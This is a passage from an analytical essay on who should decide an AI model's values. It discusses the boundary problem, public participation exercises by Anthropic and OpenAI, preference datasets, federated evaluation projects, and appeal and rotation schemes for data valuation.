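The stronger protection is to exclude some matters from the vote. For example, a rule that the assistant must not lie to patients who ask for their prognosis can bind the majority in both groups. Such a rule is compatible with democracy, as a bill of rights is. But people disagree about which rights exist and what they require, and some families in B may see a right to be told as merely one of A's values. A developer who says a rule should not be put to a vote therefore has to justify it to the people who would vote against it.

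### Who chooses the voters?

Someone also has to choose the procedure and the people who take part. If a vote decides this, someone must first decide who may vote, which raises the same question again. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The usual answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that this principle would, in its best form, give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He reasons that whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Avoiding this circle requires including everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

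The choice of electorate can change the result. Suppose a hospital asks its 100 patients, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, to vote on how the assistant should handle a prognosis. If everyone votes with their group, A wins 60 to 40. But the hospital might also include relatives, since they are affected too. If it invites one for each A patient and three for each B patient, because B's families are more involved in these decisions, B wins 160 to 120. Both electorates are defensible, and anyone who knows how the groups will vote can pick the winner by choosing the electorate.

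Researchers have proposed narrower tests. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) count a group as a legitimate stakeholder if a system's decision materially affects the group's welfare, rights, institutional role, domain authority or accountability obligations. In the hospital, this would include patients, relatives, doctors and perhaps insurers, but the test leaves open how much each should count. Ziems and colleagues admit that listing everyone indirectly affected can seem intractable, and suggest looking first for people who are poorly represented in design decisions and those the system is most likely to harm.

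Making decisions locally also makes it easier to determine who should have a say. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that an assistant's principles should come from fair social deliberation and have people's active endorsement, and that they may vary with the practice and with local customs. A hospital can consult its own patients about its assistant without first settling who should have a say worldwide. Such consultation is harder for a general chatbot whose default answers reach every country.

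None of these replies gives the first procedure a perfect foundation, but parliaments and courts don't have one either. A developer can begin with a reasonable electorate, include doubtful cases, and let people who were left out challenge the boundary later. The regress is a much less serious objection if those people can amend the procedure than if nobody can reopen it. Ratto and colleagues propose something similar on a smaller scale for systems that represent several social roles. They treat the selection of roles as a governance decision and want systems to record why a role was used and whether anyone contested it.

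### What public input has changed

AI companies have run several public participation exercises, and research consortia have had to agree on how to evaluate shared models. These efforts differ mainly in how much the participants could decide.

| Procedure | Who took part | What they could decide | What changed | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults | They proposed principles and voted on them | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude | Anthropic |
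| OpenAI's collective alignment project, 2025 | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | They ranked prepared answers and gave reasons | Some parts of the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| Model Spec revision, October 2026 | OpenAI | It wrote the text and set the boundaries | Five core values and much less guidance on style | OpenAI |
| PRISM dataset, 2024 | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | They rated chatbots' answers | Nothing directly | Whoever trains on the data |
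| MELLODDY, 2019 to 2022 | Ten pharmaceutical companies | They agreed joint rules, and each kept its own test data | A shared model for drug discovery | The companies |

Anthropic ran its exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on one another's. The researchers favoured statements with high "group-aware consensus". Polis sorts voters into groups by how they vote, and this measure multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so a large group can't give a statement a high score on its own. Ignoring a small statistical correction, a statement supported by 90% of group A and 20% of group B scores 0.18, while one supported by 55% of each scores 0.30, although the average across the two groups is 55% in both cases.

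The method answers the worry about majorities well, but it does so by leaving out whatever divides the groups. Neither "tell the patient" nor "leave it to the family" would win support across the groups, so the public's list would contain no principle on the prognosis and the developer would again choose the default. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, with similar ability in language and mathematics. This result favours the content of the public's principles, but the participants could not make Anthropic adopt them, and only Americans took part.

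OpenAI's project concerned the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking, but didn't review the Spec itself. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

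An average agreement of 80% can hide a group that mostly disagrees. If group A had three times as many people as group B, 93% agreement in A and 41% in B would average 80%. The comparison also depends on the model that applied the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. Running the same model without the Spec would help show how much of the agreement was due to the Spec.

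The sample implicitly gave some groups more weight than others. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has around 4% of the world's population, and all of them had to read English. OpenAI describes the group as diverse but small and lists the English requirement as a source of bias.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less likely to change rules that stood higher in the Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI reasonably argued against simply following the rankings, because people judging a single answer may not consider effects such as mass political persuasion. But the researchers could have asked participants about those effects, and they didn't go back to check whether the proposals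 matched what participants had meant.

OpenAI lists legitimacy among the project's limitations, mainly because automated steps can be hard for people to interpret. A more basic limitation is that participants could only advise. The project also focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. Like Anthropic's exercise, it is therefore least useful for disputed questions, where the choice of reference population matters most.

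In a March 2026 account of its usual process, OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec and that staff from many departments approve the final version. It also says that many past changes came from public feedback, and that people can often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. This is useful evidence about discussion inside one company, but its staff chose to work there, so their consensus is weak evidence about whether A and B would agree.

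The October 2026 revision kept this arrangement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around values that include faithfulness to human intent and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

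It lets users explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one merely from a guess about what they would like to hear. People in B who disagree with their group are therefore less likely to get an answer based on a guess about their views. However, everyone who doesn't ask gets the default.

Large preference datasets give participants less influence over any particular model, but they let more people use the results. PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues, links each participant's ratings to a survey of their background and views. Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) contains nearly 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in five countries. OpenAI also published the data from its 2025 project. Outsiders can use such data to weight the groups differently and check whether a developer's conclusions hold. However, the raters have no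 say in the weights, and a developer can train on ratings from a single country even if the dataset covers 75.

The companies in MELLODDY had much more power, because the project could not go ahead without their data. Each kept its compounds and test results private and measured the shared model on its own held-out data, so no partner had to accept a competitor's test set as the standard, though they still needed common rules for preparing the data. Using separate test sets worked because part of the model was private to each company, and because each mainly wanted to know whether joining had improved its own predictions. It would not settle how to divide a common payment.

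Karargyris and colleagues (2023) describe MedPerf, a platform hospitals can use to test models on their own patients' data. A committee defines the medical task, the performance measure and the reference procedure. Hospitals then run the submitted models and approve the release of results. They can refuse to join a test, but the committee still defines what counts as doing well. In both federations, institutions negotiated with one another, and the patients whose records or treatment were at stake had no direct vote.

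### Disclosure, appeal and rotation

A developer who isn't ready to share the decision can still make it easier to inspect and challenge. Naggita and LaChance propose Data Valuation Cards, or DValCards, which would accompany data values and report their intended use, design choices and performance. The idea follows earlier documents such as datasheets for datasets and model cards. The cards are meant for people affected by the values as well as those who calculate them.

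A card for groups A and B could show whose data the validation set came from and each group's score under both references. Diehl and Wilson note that evaluators seldom repeat a valuation with other test sets and models, probably because a single calculation already takes a lot of computation. They also suggest that an honest evaluator can find specifications that guard against bias by using the same search methods a biased one could use to favour a group. The card could also report the range of scores from such a search.

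Disclosure works best when readers can act on it. If B's contributors can sell their ratings elsewhere or bargain together, the card strengthens their position. Otherwise they learn why they are paid less but can do nothing about it. Publishing the validation cases would let contributors tailor their data to the test, so an evaluator may have to describe the set without releasing it, or show it only to an auditor.

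An appeal lets contributors act on the information. B might complain that the evaluator miscalculated the score, which an independent auditor can check by running the valuation again. Or B might accept the calculation but object to using only A's raters. Rerunning the valuation can't resolve that objection, so the appeal body needs the power to change the validation set or its weights. LaCroix argues that alignment needs continuing institutions through which affected communities can contest and reshape such decisions. An appeal to the manager who chose the reference would fall well short of that requirement.

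One drawback of appeals is that saboteurs can file them too, including careful ones who pass for members of a minority. An appeal body could limit the damage by restoring the standing of contributors who win their appeals without giving them extra weight.

Rotating the evaluator spreads the power to set the standard over time. The schedule weights the groups just as a mixed validation set would. If group A supplies the validation set in three rounds out of four, the average scores are the same as with a set that is three quarters A. Bommasani suggests that regularly updating benchmarks may help keep an evaluation's power legitimate, and rotation could likewise stop one group's early choice from becoming permanent.

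The order of turns matters if scores have immediate consequences. Suppose A goes first and the developer removes every contributor with a negative score. B is removed after one round and never evaluates anyone. If B had gone first, A would have been removed instead. Rotation can protect both groups only if the developer waits until each has had a turn before excluding anyone, and if the group whose turn it is can't change the schedule.
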